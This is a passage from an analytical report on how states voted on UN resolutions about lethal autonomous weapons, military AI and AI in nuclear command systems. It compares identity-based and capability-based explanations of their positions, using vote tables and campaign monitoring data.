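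The change also appeared in votes on the Assembly's annual resolution supporting the landmine treaty. In committee, yes votes fell from 166 in 2024 to 154 in 2025 and abstentions rose from 15 to 23. All five departing states explained their votes in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will, and none had done so the year before.

If threat also decided votes on autonomous weapons, the states that left the landmine treaty should be the ones that did not vote yes. The table compares nine European states in or near Russia's reach.

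| State | Land border with Russia | Landmine treaty in 2025 | Autonomous weapons, Assembly 2024 | Withheld a yes in committee, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Yes | Gave notice to leave | Abstained | No |
| Latvia | Yes | Gave notice to leave | Abstained | No |
| Lithuania | Yes | Gave notice to leave | Abstained | No |
| Poland | Yes | Gave notice to leave | Abstained | Yes |
| Ukraine | Yes | Suspended obligations | Abstained | Did not vote |
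| Romania | No | Stayed | Abstained | No |
| Finland | Yes | Gave notice to leave | Yes | No |
| Norway | Yes | Stayed | Yes | No |
| Moldova | No | Stayed | Yes | No |

Finland is the hardest case for the threat explanation. It has the longest border with Russia of any NATO member and left the landmine treaty for much the same reason as the Baltic states, yet it voted for the autonomous weapons resolution in 2024. Moldova has Russian troops in its breakaway region of Transnistria, and it co-sponsored the resolution in 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania abstained while they were still full members of the landmine treaty and voted yes after giving notice to leave it.

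These governments evidently treat a resolution that imposes no ban differently from a treaty that forbids them a weapon. The withdrawals are good evidence that threat affects which binding commitments a state will accept, but they would not have helped a forecaster predict the next vote.

Treating all of Russia's neighbours as one group makes threat look more important than it is. Fourteen countries share a land border with Russia, and 13 of them voted in 2024. Eight of those did not vote yes, compared with 10 of the other 171 voting states, including Russia. But three of the eight, Belarus, China and North Korea, are Russia's partners, so a "borders Russia" variable would combine states that fear Russia with states that side with it.

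### Allies under a nuclear umbrella

Alliances might matter more than borders, and the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command systems is a good place to look for their effect. Its main paragraphs, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demand human control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons no longer exist. They also urge nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that AI will not decide on its own to use them.

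The United States, the United Kingdom and France had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of such decisions, so the resolution's main demand was close to their own policy. They still asked for a vote on it, as Russia did, and gave a joint explanation of their position. Nuclear-armed states led the opposition, and many of the allies they protect abstained. The United States promises to defend its NATO partners, Australia, Japan and South Korea with nuclear weapons if necessary (the "nuclear umbrella"). These countries could account for most of the 44 abstentions.

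The next table sets the result beside three other Assembly votes from the same session.

| Resolution, 2025 | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons systems | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 119 | 45 | 12 |

The nuclear command text received almost the same number of yes votes as the resolution on the nuclear ban treaty, and about 50 fewer than the general resolution on military AI. The states that did not vote for it were probably protecting nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation on which the alliances rely, rather than objecting to human control of AI. Alliance loyalty can therefore strongly affect a vote on AI, at least when the text concerns the protecting ally's most important weapons.

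NATO allies did not follow the United States when it changed its vote on autonomous weapons. In 2024 the United States voted yes, and six of NATO's 32 members abstained. In 2025 it voted no, and only Poland and Türkiye abstained. If allies copied their protector, abstentions should have risen. Israel, which is outside NATO but depends heavily on American support, did follow the United States, moving from abstention to no.

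American influence may work earlier, while diplomats are still drafting the text. In an editorial in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 22, No. 6*, the disarmament campaigner Acheson (2024) writes that nuclear-armed governments managed to "significantly water down" the 2024 plan for consultations on autonomous weapons. An ally could then vote for the text without displeasing Washington. The explanations of vote also suggest that allies coordinate. In 2024 the American delegation spoke for a group of states, and in 2025 the British delegation did so while the United States spoke for itself. This change is consistent with the United States leaving a common position that its allies kept.

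### Group statements and the members that ignore them

The Non-Aligned Movement, formed by countries outside the Cold War blocs, wants a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020). In the First Committee in 2024, Indonesia's delegate welcomed efforts towards binding rules on the movement's behalf, according to a United Nations meeting summary. When states voted a few weeks later, eight of the movement's members did not vote yes: Belarus, Fiji, India, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Saudi Arabia and Syria.

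Membership in the Non-Aligned Movement has not predicted votes well. A little over 60 per cent of UN members belong to it, so if membership made no difference, they would cast about that share of the noes and abstentions. They cast 10 of 15 in the 2023 General Assembly vote, 8 of 18 in 2024 and 6 of 13 in 2025. Members were therefore about as likely as other states to vote no or abstain in 2023, and somewhat less likely afterwards.

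The movement's members seem more united on texts that the movement itself proposes. In November 2025, Belarus told the First Committee that it supported every resolution the movement had submitted under the agenda heading being discussed, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). In the same speech, it said it was abstaining on the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI. Austria drafted the autonomous weapons resolutions, so members that voted against them were not opposing the movement's own texts.

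African states have been more united. Benin spoke for a group of them in April and August 2018, calling for negotiations "at the earliest" and a ban on weapons outside human control. Yet by 2020 only eight African states were on Human Rights Watch's list of 30 countries that had individually called for a ban. Cameroon had not commented, and Burkina Faso, although a party to the CCW, had attended none of its meetings on the subject from 2014 to 2019. In the 2024 Assembly vote, all 51 African states that took part voted yes. If region had no connection with the vote, the chance that none of the eighteen states that voted no or abstained would be African is about 2 in 1,000.

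This could be because governments without a policy of their own relied on a regional one. They could also have all reached the same view independently, perhaps because few of them could build the weapons. The unity was not permanent, since four African states did not vote yes in 2023 and one did not in 2025.

A common statement may require little of European Union members. On 23 October 2024, the *EU Statement* (2024) on conventional weapons reaffirmed the bloc's commitment to humanitarian law and the protection of civilians, and Ukraine aligned itself with the text. Less than six weeks later, Ukraine and five EU members abstained in the Assembly.

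Two Latin American countries, Argentina and Nicaragua, abandoned both their region's position and their own. Both are on Human Rights Watch's list of countries that had called for a ban, and both had joined the rest of the region in the Belén Communiqué. Nicaragua abstained in 2024 and 2025, and Argentina abstained in 2025. Their other votes help to explain these abstentions.

### Placing states on a line

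A state's votes on unrelated subjects can show whom it sides with. In 2024 the Assembly condemned the use of chemical weapons in Syria and against the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* lists the nine states that voted against: China, Iran, Mali, Nicaragua, Niger, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Zimbabwe. Six of the nine also did not vote yes on autonomous weapons that day, compared with 12 of the other 175 voting states. A forecast that every state except these nine would vote yes would have made 15 errors, three fewer than the blind guess. For the 2025 committee vote, the same forecast would have made at most 11 errors, compared with 13 for the blind guess.

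However, the Assembly held nearly 200 votes that day, and anyone who searches them will find one that fits. A sounder method uses them all. The political scientists Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten published the standard version in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2017. It gives each state a yearly position on a line, called its "ideal point", based on its votes. States that usually vote alike end up close together. The United States is near one end, and the line roughly measures how far a government supports the international order that Washington has led.

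The calculation works out the states' positions and the character of each resolution together. In simplified form, a state's inclination to support a resolution is

inclination = *b* × position + chance,

where *b* measures how strongly the resolution divides states along the line. The state votes no if its inclination is below a lower threshold, yes if it is above an upper one, and abstains in between. Suppose *b* is 1, the thresholds are −2 and −1, and the chance element follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A state at 0 would vote yes with a probability of 84 per cent, abstain with 14 and vote no with 2. For a state at −1.5 the probabilities would be 31, 38 and 31 per cent.

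Simpler measures, which count how often two countries vote the same way, can mislead because the agenda changes. If the Assembly holds more votes on a subject that isolates the United States, every other state will seem to have moved away from it, even if no government has changed its mind. Bailey and colleagues avoid this by using resolutions that come back year after year with the same content, so a different vote on one of them suggests that the state has changed its position.

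Argentina shows how such a measure might help. In 2024 only Argentina, Israel, Micronesia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a First Committee resolution promoting multilateralism, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Argentina was also one of five states, along with Israel and the United States, to vote against an Assembly resolution on nuclear proliferation in the Middle East. President Javier Milei, an admirer of Donald Trump, had taken office the previous December. On autonomous weapons, Argentina voted yes in 2024, as the United States did, and abstained in 2025, when the United States voted no. A forecast based only on each state's last vote was wrong about Argentina and eight other states, but Argentina's other votes were some warning of the change. However, Micronesia also often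 sided with Washington, and it does not appear among the states that withheld a yes in 2025.

The measure would have given less warning about the United States. In 2024 the First Committee approved without a vote texts on an arms race in outer space, on environmental standards in disarmament and on the report of the UN Disarmament Commission. In 2025 the United States asked for a vote on all three, and UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025) records its delegate announcing a vote against the outer space text. The American vote against the text on autonomous weapons was therefore part of a much wider change. An ideal point calculated from the 2025 votes would capture that change, but only after it had happened.

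A single line also works poorly when states at its two ends vote the same way. In 2025 Israel, the United States, Belarus, North Korea and Russia all voted against a text on autonomous weapons. If *b* is positive, the model predicts that support rises steadily towards the American end of the line, and if *b* is negative, that it falls. Neither fits this vote, so the estimate of *b* would tend to be near zero, and the vote would look almost unrelated to alignment. Adding the square of each state's position would help, because the model could then fit a vote in which both extremes oppose a text that the middle supports.

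### Separating group loyalty from values

No published study appears to have used ideal points to predict the votes on autonomous weapons. A regression that did so would need each state's ideal point from earlier years, calculated without resolutions on AI or conventional weapons so that the predictor did not include the votes being predicted. It would also need the square of that ideal point, military capability, any nuclear guarantee, and a measure of threat that distinguishes a hostile neighbour from a friendly one. It would measure declared values by coding General Debate speeches.

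Group loyalty should be measured separately, for example as the share of the other members of a state's group that voted yes the previous time. Leaving out the state itself keeps its own past vote from helping to predict its next one. If declared values still predicted votes among states whose groups had voted the same way, that would be evidence that values matter apart from loyalty. If values no longer predicted votes, loyalty would be the more likely explanation, though not the only possible one, because governments tend to join groups that already share their views.

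Ideal points complicate this test because they reflect more than alliances. They are estimated from a state's past votes, which depend on its values, its interests and pressure from its allies. A regression that includes the ideal point therefore tests only whether declared values help to distinguish states that usually vote alike. If they do not, values could still matter, because they might have shaped the whole voting record.

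There may also be too few dissenters to test several predictors at once. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten cases of the rarer outcome for each predictor, and only 18 states voted no or abstained in 2024, which is enough for one or two predictors. The paragraph votes could provide more variation, because more states abstained on the contested paragraphs than on the whole text. But a delegation's 19 votes on one afternoon are not independent of each other, and neither are its votes in successive years.

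## States whose values and capability point in different directions

The identity theory and the capability theory predict the same position for most states, including Austria and Russia, so their positions are not evidence for one theory over the other. The informative cases are capable states that declare restraint and weak states that do not.

The next table sorts some of the most discussed states by declared restraint and capability. A state counts as declaring restraint only if it has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions or renounced aggressive war in its constitution. This avoids inferring values from speeches about autonomous weapons. A general commitment to peace is not enough, since even Russia's constitution has contained one since 2020. A state counts as capable if it has an advanced arms industry.

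| | Advanced arms industry | Little advanced arms industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint declared** | Identity predicts support, capability predicts resistance: Germany, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, South Korea | Both predict support: Austria, Burundi, Mali, Nicaragua |
| **Restraint not declared** | Both predict resistance: China, India, Israel, Russia, United States | Identity predicts resistance, capability predicts support: Belarus |

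The identity theory's prediction for Belarus is the weakest in the table, because not declaring restraint is different from declaring the opposite. The classification of Belarus is also borderline. Since a referendum in February 2022, its constitution has ruled out military aggression from its territory, but the vote took place three days after Russian troops invaded Ukraine from there. Taking that clause at face value would move Belarus to the group in which both theories predict support, and both would then be wrong.

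Neither values nor capability correctly predicts every vote by Burundi, Mali and Nicaragua. All three are militarily weak and belong to the cluster munitions treaty, yet each has voted no or abstained at least once on autonomous weapons.

### Why the votes favour any theory that predicts support

All five capable states that declare restraint voted yes in 2024 and again in committee in 2025, as the identity theory predicts. But 90 per cent of voting states voted yes in 2024, so five states picked at random would all have voted yes about 59 per cent of the time.

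Belarus voted no in all three Assembly votes, which also fits the identity theory. But Belarus stands out only because it voted no, and a fair test has to include every weak state that has not declared restraint. In the earlier count by military spending and treaty membership, most small spenders outside the treaty voted yes, as the capability theory predicts. All the large spenders inside the treaty also voted yes, as the identity theory predicts. Nearly every state votes yes, so any theory that predicts support would do well in either group.

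A better test needs an outcome that commits governments to more. Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring team, classifies governments by their statements in the Assembly and the CCW. It counted 127 countries in favour of a ban, 12 against and 53 without a clear stance, according to *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (Fleck, 2026). Only about 30 countries had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2020, so the 127 probably include many that want a treaty that combines bans and limits.

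The twelve opponents are Australia, Belarus, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Poland, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Nine of them are among the fifteen largest military spenders. Predicting that exactly those fifteen would oppose a treaty would have produced nine errors, compared with twelve for predicting no opposition. On the 2024 vote, the same rule did worse than predicting no opposition.

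A record of restraint, measured by membership of the cluster munitions treaty, helped predict which states would vote for the mild 2024 resolution, but not which would oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons. Excluding the large spenders that belong to the cluster munitions treaty cut the errors on the 2024 vote from 19 to 13. On the list of opponents, the errors stayed at nine because the exclusion correctly removed France, Germany and Italy but wrongly removed Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom.

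The difference between nine errors and twelve is small, and campaigners decided which states counted as opponents. They may also have looked more closely at large military powers than at small states. Still, the cut-off of fifteen came from the test on the votes, so nobody chose it to fit this list.

The UN General Assembly's record of the 2025 committee votes provides a third measure, the vote on the operative paragraph that asked the CCW parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations". The table compares the states discussed in this section.

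| State | Assembly vote, 2024 | Committee vote, 2025 | Paragraph on future negotiations, 2025 | Among the twelve opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Norway | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
| Pakistan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | Abstained | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
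| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| United States | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Belarus | No | No | No | Yes |
| Burundi | Yes | Abstained | Did not vote | No |
| Mali | Yes | Yes | Did not vote | No |
| Nicaragua | Abstained | Abstained | Yes | No |

### Capable states that declare restraint

Four of the five states express restraint in their constitutions. In Article 9 of Japan's constitution, the people "forever renounce war", and South Korea's commits the country to "renounce all aggressive wars". The preamble to Germany's Basic Law expresses a determination to "promote world peace", and a later article outlaws preparations for a war of aggression. The Dutch constitution obliges the government to promote "the development of the international legal order". Norway has no comparable clause, but diplomats finished negotiating the landmine treaty in Oslo in 1997, and governments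 signed the cluster munitions treaty there in 2008.

The strength of these declarations does not match the five states' support for a treaty. Japan's renunciation of war is the most sweeping, but Japan and South Korea are the weakest supporters in the group. Both abstained on the paragraph about future negotiations and on the tenth paragraph of the preamble, while Germany, the Netherlands and Norway voted for both paragraphs. The capability theory does not rank the five correctly either, since Germany has by far the largest military budget and supported every part of the text that came to a separate vote.

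Alliances cannot explain the split, because the United States protects all five countries. Hostile neighbours could explain it better, since Japan and South Korea are close to North Korea and China, but Norway borders Russia and voted like Germany. Regional neighbours may also influence positions. The three European governments prepare theirs among neighbours that mostly want limits, while Japan and South Korea have no such group. Five countries are too few to test these explanations.

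The five may also have less capability in autonomous weapons than the first table indicates. In 2020 Human Rights Watch named six countries that were investing heavily in these weapons (China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and two, Australia and Turkey, that were making some investment. Of the five, only South Korea is among those eight countries. Samsung built a sentry gun for South Korea's border with the North that can detect intruders and fire at them, although its makers and the military have said that a person decides whether to shoot.

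On this measure, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway had less to lose than their arms industries suggest, and both theories predict that they would support rules. Only South Korea remains a clear test. It voted yes on the resolution and abstained on negotiations, so its record partly supports each theory.

These governments might also have to give up little under the measures they support. Dutch warships have carried the Goalkeeper, an automatic gun designed in the Netherlands to shoot down incoming missiles, since the 1980s. The Dutch government wants to ban systems that can change their own task or goal without human approval, and the Goalkeeper cannot do that. A country can therefore declare restraint, support a ban and keep the autonomous weapons it already owns. Such a position is consistent with the capability theory, provided that the theory accounts for which weapons the ban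 would cover.

Germany's domestic promises went further than its diplomacy. In their 2018 coalition agreement, the governing parties promised to work for a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons beyond human control. German diplomats had recently joined France in proposing only a political declaration. Badell and Schmitt found that Germany regarded the declaration as a step towards binding rules, so the two positions were compatible. But a forecaster who relied on the coalition agreement would have wrongly expected Germany to join Austria in demanding a treaty in 2018.

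Canada is a similar case outside the group of five. Human Rights Watch quotes the Canadian government as having "no plans to ever acquire" fully autonomous weapons. In December 2019, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau instructed the foreign minister to advance international efforts to ban them. By August 2020, Canadian officials had not supported negotiations on a new treaty.

Australia is harder for the identity theory to explain, because its government opposed a treaty in humanitarian terms. It argued that autonomous technology has "distinct benefits for the promotion of humanitarian outcomes", including fewer civilian casualties. Australia belongs to the cluster munitions treaty and votes yes in the Assembly, but it is among the twelve opponents of a ban. Its speeches contain plenty of humanitarian language, but a researcher who coded them for it would learn little about which rules Australia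 would accept.

### Weak states that withheld support

Belarus's position hardened while its own military capability changed little. In May 2014 it called itself "flexible" about negotiating a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. In November 2019 it objected to the "indiscriminate, disproportionate use" of fully autonomous weapons and to their use against civilians, both of which humanitarian law already forbids. Since 2023 it has voted every year against the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. Between 2014 and 2023, the Belarusian government came to depend much more heavily on Russia, especially after the mass protests of 2020.

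Belarus does not always vote with Russia. In 2025 it abstained on the committee's text on AI in the military domain, which Russia opposed. But on autonomous weapons, both states voted against the paragraph about future negotiations and the paragraph placing the subject on the next year's agenda. Belarus's relations with Russia are the best available explanation, though they do not explain why it sided with Russia on autonomous weapons and not on military AI.

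Nicaragua's record is more favourable to a treaty than its abstentions suggest. In 2025 it voted for all three operative paragraphs on which the committee voted separately, including the one about future negotiations. It abstained on some paragraphs of the preamble and then on the whole text. Human Rights Watch had listed it among the countries calling for a ban, and its votes on the operative paragraphs were consistent with that position.

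Japan did the reverse, abstaining on the paragraph about future negotiations and voting yes on the text as a whole. In a data set of final votes, Japan fits the identity theory and Nicaragua fits neither theory. In a data set of votes on the negotiations paragraph, Japan does not fit the identity theory and Nicaragua fits both theories, so the choice of vote matters as much here as the choice of predictor.

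Mali voted no on autonomous weapons in 2023 and yes in 2024 and 2025. Its 2023 vote with Russia was not surprising, because its military government had brought in Russian mercenaries from the end of 2021 and told UN peacekeepers to leave in June 2023. But Mali stayed close to Russia afterwards, and on the day it voted yes in December 2024, it also sided with Russia on chemical weapons. Mali's alignment, declared values and arsenal all changed too little to explain its new vote.

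Burundi moved the other way on autonomous weapons, from yes in 2024 to no in 2025. In the same session it voted against the text on AI in the military domain and, according to the United Nations, was one of only nine states to oppose the resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. The capability theory predicted support from a small, poor country with no AI industry to protect, and Burundi's membership of the cluster munitions treaty was also a reason to expect support. The government may have made a general decision about AI resolutions, or may have sided with other opponents.

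### Pakistan's ban

Pakistan has nuclear weapons and a large army, but in May 2013 it became the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. It voted yes in 2024 and 2025 and supported the paragraph on future negotiations. At first sight, this is strong evidence against the capability theory.

Pakistan supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but its votes on nuclear weapons suggest that this position may reflect its interests as well as its values. In 2025, India and Pakistan cast the only two votes against one preamble paragraph of Japan's annual resolution on nuclear disarmament, which 151 states supported. They also voted against two paragraphs of a resolution on nuclear proliferation in the Middle East, alongside Argentina, Israel and North Korea. Pakistan resists some limits affecting weapons it already has, and supports a ban on weapons that its main rival can better afford.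 In 2024, India spent nearly nine times as much on its armed forces as Pakistan did, according to SIPRI.

India and Pakistan make a useful comparison because they have much in common. Both built nuclear weapons outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, both belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, and both have constitutions that commit the state to promoting international peace. Each regards the other as a threat. Yet they take different positions on a treaty, and one obvious difference between them is that India is richer and better armed. That favours a version of the capability theory in which a government compares its prospects with those of its rival. Total spending is a poor measure of these relative prospects, because Pakistan's budget is large by the standards of most UN members.

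Pakistan's record gives the identity theory some support. Pakistan has called for a ban on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, during which it acquired armed drones and first used one in combat in 2015. In May 2025 it fought India for four days, and both countries sent large numbers of drones. Six months later Pakistan voted yes again. If it supported a ban only because it had nothing to lose, that support should have begun to weaken. However, the evidence for Pakistan's declared restraint comes from its statements about autonomous weapons, so using that restraint to explain its votes would be circular. Its constitution does not explain them either, because India's has much the same clause.

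### China's ban on use

In April 2018 China called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, then explained that it wanted to ban only their use, not their development or production, according to Human Rights Watch. It had earlier warned that such weapons "present considerable uncertainties" for compliance with humanitarian law and cited the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. By 2020 it had not explicitly repeated the call.

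A ban on use alone has precedent in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but left states free to make and store them. Many did, partly so they could retaliate. Such a rule suits a state that expects to be among the leaders in autonomous weapons, because it can keep developing and producing them. It also avoids the inspection problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because states don't have to open their factories to inspectors. But after an attack, investigators might find it very hard to establish whether a person or the software chose the target.

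The capability theory would expect the limited scope of China's proposed ban, which Human Rights Watch calls unsurprising given how advanced the country is in pursuing the weapons. The identity theory can still explain why China asked for a ban at all when the United States and Russia did not. Neither theory predicts China's votes exactly. Its 2018 call for a ban, taken at face value, would have suggested a yes vote and its arsenal alone a no, but China abstained every time.

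China's vote on the resolution on AI in the military domain is more revealing. The Netherlands and South Korea first proposed it in 2024. The 2025 version urged states to address the "opportunities and challenges" of military AI and provided for a three-day meeting in 2026. China voted for the whole text and for all fourteen paragraphs that the committee voted on separately. In the same session, it abstained on every contested paragraph about autonomous weapons.

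China accepted a text that mentioned no treaty and withheld support from one that looked ahead to negotiations, so it was not resisting all international discussion of its military AI. The capability theory predicts these votes if it is about binding limits, as it is in Péczeli's account of arms control. But it does not explain why the country most similar to China in capability voted against the text on military AI that China accepted.

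### The American reversal

The United States voted for the first two resolutions on autonomous weapons, in 2023 and 2024, but against the third, both in committee and in the full Assembly. The campaign's 2026 total does not show how the United States voted. At the November 2026 review conference, the United States was still resisting a commitment to binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

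The United States changed its vote on AI in the military domain at the same time. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it supported a similar text in 2024, then joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in opposing its successor. The American delegation said the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under centralised control. The committee approved the resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.

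The American arsenal barely changed in that year, so the capability theory cannot explain the timing. Changes in the texts explain it better, but not fully. The new resolution on autonomous weapons mentioned future negotiations, which Washington opposed, but it also returned the work to Geneva, which Washington wanted. A government that objected only to negotiations could have voted against the paragraph mentioning them and abstained on the whole resolution. The United States also voted against the fourth operative paragraph, joined only by Belarus, North Korea and Russia. In the text the UN General Assembly adopted, that paragraph only puts the subject on the following year's agenda. In 2023 the United States had supported a resolution that included a similar agenda request.

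The paragraph votes on the two texts also suggest that autonomous weapons were not the main American concern.

| Separate votes in committee, 2025 | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, autonomous weapons text (11 paragraphs) | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| United States, military AI text (14 paragraphs) | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| China, autonomous weapons text (11 paragraphs) | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| China, military AI text (14 paragraphs) | 14 | 0 | 0 |

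The United States cast the only vote against three paragraphs of the military AI text. The delegation objected to wider UN involvement in AI, which the text could have led to. The text should have threatened American weapons less than the one on autonomous weapons did, because it was broader and vaguer and did not look ahead to a treaty.

The government had expressed this outlook elsewhere before the votes. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In September, at a Security Council debate on AI, the White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". The order and the speech gave good reason to expect a no vote in November on the military AI text and some reason to expect one on autonomous weapons, while a forecast based on the previous vote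 would have been wrong on both.

This is the clearest case in the voting record of declared outlook predicting a state's position, and it meets most of the conditions for a fair test. The documents predated the vote, were not about autonomous weapons, and supported a specific prediction that the capability theory did not. Klare observes, however, that the American position also reflects technology companies' claims that even mild controls threaten their development of advanced models, so the declared outlook may have followed from a commercial interest. The United States also voted against many other texts that year, so a general distrust of the UN would have predicted the same result.

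The successful prediction also relied on the government's values rather than the nation's. The United States has the same constitution and belongs to the same arms treaties as in 2024, so a prediction based on those measures of its identity would have been no change. Only the new administration's statements indicated a change. As in Catalinac's study of Japan, recent statements were a better guide to policy than the constitution.

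American policy on a treaty has hardly changed. The US delegation called treaty negotiations premature in 2019, and the government still opposes a treaty. The capability theory predicted this position correctly throughout. The change of outlook explains why the United States stopped voting for resolutions that did not require a treaty.

### India's changing vote

India voted no in 2023, abstained in 2024 and voted yes in committee in 2025. It was not among the thirteen states that voted no or abstained in the full Assembly that December. Judging by these votes alone, India seems to be slowly moving toward supporting a treaty.

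In committee in 2025, India voted for the whole resolution but abstained on its paragraph about future negotiations. It also abstained on the first operative paragraph, which even the United States supported. Nine other states, including China, Israel and Russia, abstained on that paragraph too, and none of them voted for the whole resolution. A few months later, Automated Decision Research still counted India among the twelve opponents, and in September 2026 India asked the expert group for more deliberation.

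India most likely voted yes in 2025 because the text had changed. It had defended its 2024 abstention by pointing to the talks in Geneva, and the 2025 resolution no longer provided for consultations outside them. India could therefore vote for the new text without giving up its view, and it objected separately to the part about negotiations.

This reasoning does not explain India's earlier move from voting no to abstaining. If India wanted to protect the Geneva talks, it should have opposed the 2024 text at least as firmly as the 2023 one, because the 2024 text created meetings outside those talks. India may have wanted to avoid voting with Belarus, North Korea and Russia, the only states that voted no in 2024. Its published explanation does not make clear why it changed its vote.

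India's military capability and the threats it faces also do not predict the direction of change. Its large military budget and the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025 should both have made it more reluctant, but its vote became more favourable. The declared identity theory does not predict the change either, because India's view of itself as a leading voice of developing countries was much the same in all three years.

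India's position on a treaty, like the American one, fits the capability theory, but its votes mostly followed the wording of the texts. A forecaster could have predicted India's yes vote in 2025 by comparing that year's draft with India's explanation of its vote the year before, without any theory of values or weapons. The same comparison for the United States would have suggested a yes or an abstention, and only the new government's statements about AI would have corrected that forecast.

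## What predicts support when commitments become costly

India voted for the 2025 resolution as a whole but abstained on its paragraph about negotiations, so it supported only the parts that committed it to little. Other states may behave the same way. If so, declared values could predict votes well when they commit a state to nothing, while military capability could better predict support for commitments that might one day limit its weapons.

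A simple calculation shows why the two might diverge. Suppose that declaring support for a treaty earns a government goodwill worth *b*. The treaty would cost it *c* if it came into being, because the government would have to give up weapons or face criticism for staying out. If *p* is the probability that the treaty comes into being, declaring support pays when

*b* > *p* × *c*.

If declaring support earns goodwill worth 1, a country with a large drone industry that would bear a cost of 20 under the treaty will declare support only while the treaty's chances are below 5 per cent. A country with a cost of 2 will do so until they reach 50 per cent. Capable states should therefore withdraw their support first as a treaty becomes more likely. Values can offset this, because a government that wants the ban for its own sake has a lower net cost, or none.

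### From 163 states to 76

The least demanding commitment on record is the vote of 29 October 2026, when 163 states supported a First Committee resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Nine states abstained. Løvold works for Lex International, a law group that wants a treaty.

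The other counts come from Automated Decision Research, which adds up what governments have said.

| Commitment | Date | States | What a supporter had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution urging negotiations | 29 October 2026 | 163 | Cast a non-binding vote |
| Binding instrument in general | Running total, September 2026 | 130 | Declared support, alone or in a group |
| Negotiations on the expert group's text | Running total, September 2026 | 76, including 70 CCW parties | Accepted a particular draft as a starting point |

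These groups overlap without fitting inside one another, since some of the 76 have never explicitly supported a legal instrument.

All five states that voted no in October are among the twelve that the monitor lists as opposing a binding instrument. The other seven are Australia, Estonia, India, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and all except Poland voted yes in committee in 2025. Six of the seven are among the fifteen largest military spenders, and three of those six (Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom) belong to the cluster munitions treaty.

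India's reasons show that a state's capability can influence its position through fear of falling behind as well as a wish to stay ahead. India calls a binding instrument "premature" and worries about a wider "technology gap" between states, according to *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty.

Opposition accounts for only part of the fall from 163 to 130. In April 2025 the monitor listed 54 countries with no declared position and only twelve opponents. Most of the undeclared countries are small states without an arms industry, and neither theory predicted that they would take no position.

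The fall from 130 supporters to 76 has even less to do with states' views on weapons. More than 60 UN members have never joined the CCW, and only six of the 76 are among them. A Caribbean government that signed a regional declaration for a treaty may have no delegation in Geneva to endorse a draft. Among the 128 parties, 58 had not endorsed negotiations on the text by September 2026. At most eleven of those 58 can be declared opponents, because North Korea, one of the twelve declared opponents, is not a party.

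### How the monitor counts support

According to Stop Killer Robots' *Research and monitoring*, Automated Decision Research is the campaign's own monitoring and research team, created in 2021. The campaign benefits from a long list of supporters, and several of the team's coding rules tend to lengthen the list.

Under one rule, a group's statement counts as a statement by each member. The monitor listed 46 states as ready to negotiate on the text at the end of 2025, then added 26 in March 2026 and four in September. The African Group of CCW parties made a statement at the March session, so some of the 26 may not have made their own. Earlier group statements predicted votes poorly, at least in the Non-Aligned Movement.

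The figure of 130 also covers everything states have said since the monitoring began, so it may not fall when a government changes its position. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) lists Argentina as a supporter of negotiating a binding instrument, but Argentina abstained on the resolution a year later.

Conditional support is harder to code. China has called a treaty framework "the appropriate means" of dealing with the weapons but wants states to agree on a definition first. A count that sorts states into supporters, opponents and undeclared omits that condition.

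The 76 endorsements refer to drafts under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026. The expert group then deleted parts of the text before adopting it, so a government that was ready to negotiate on the August draft may like the final version less, and other governments may like it more.

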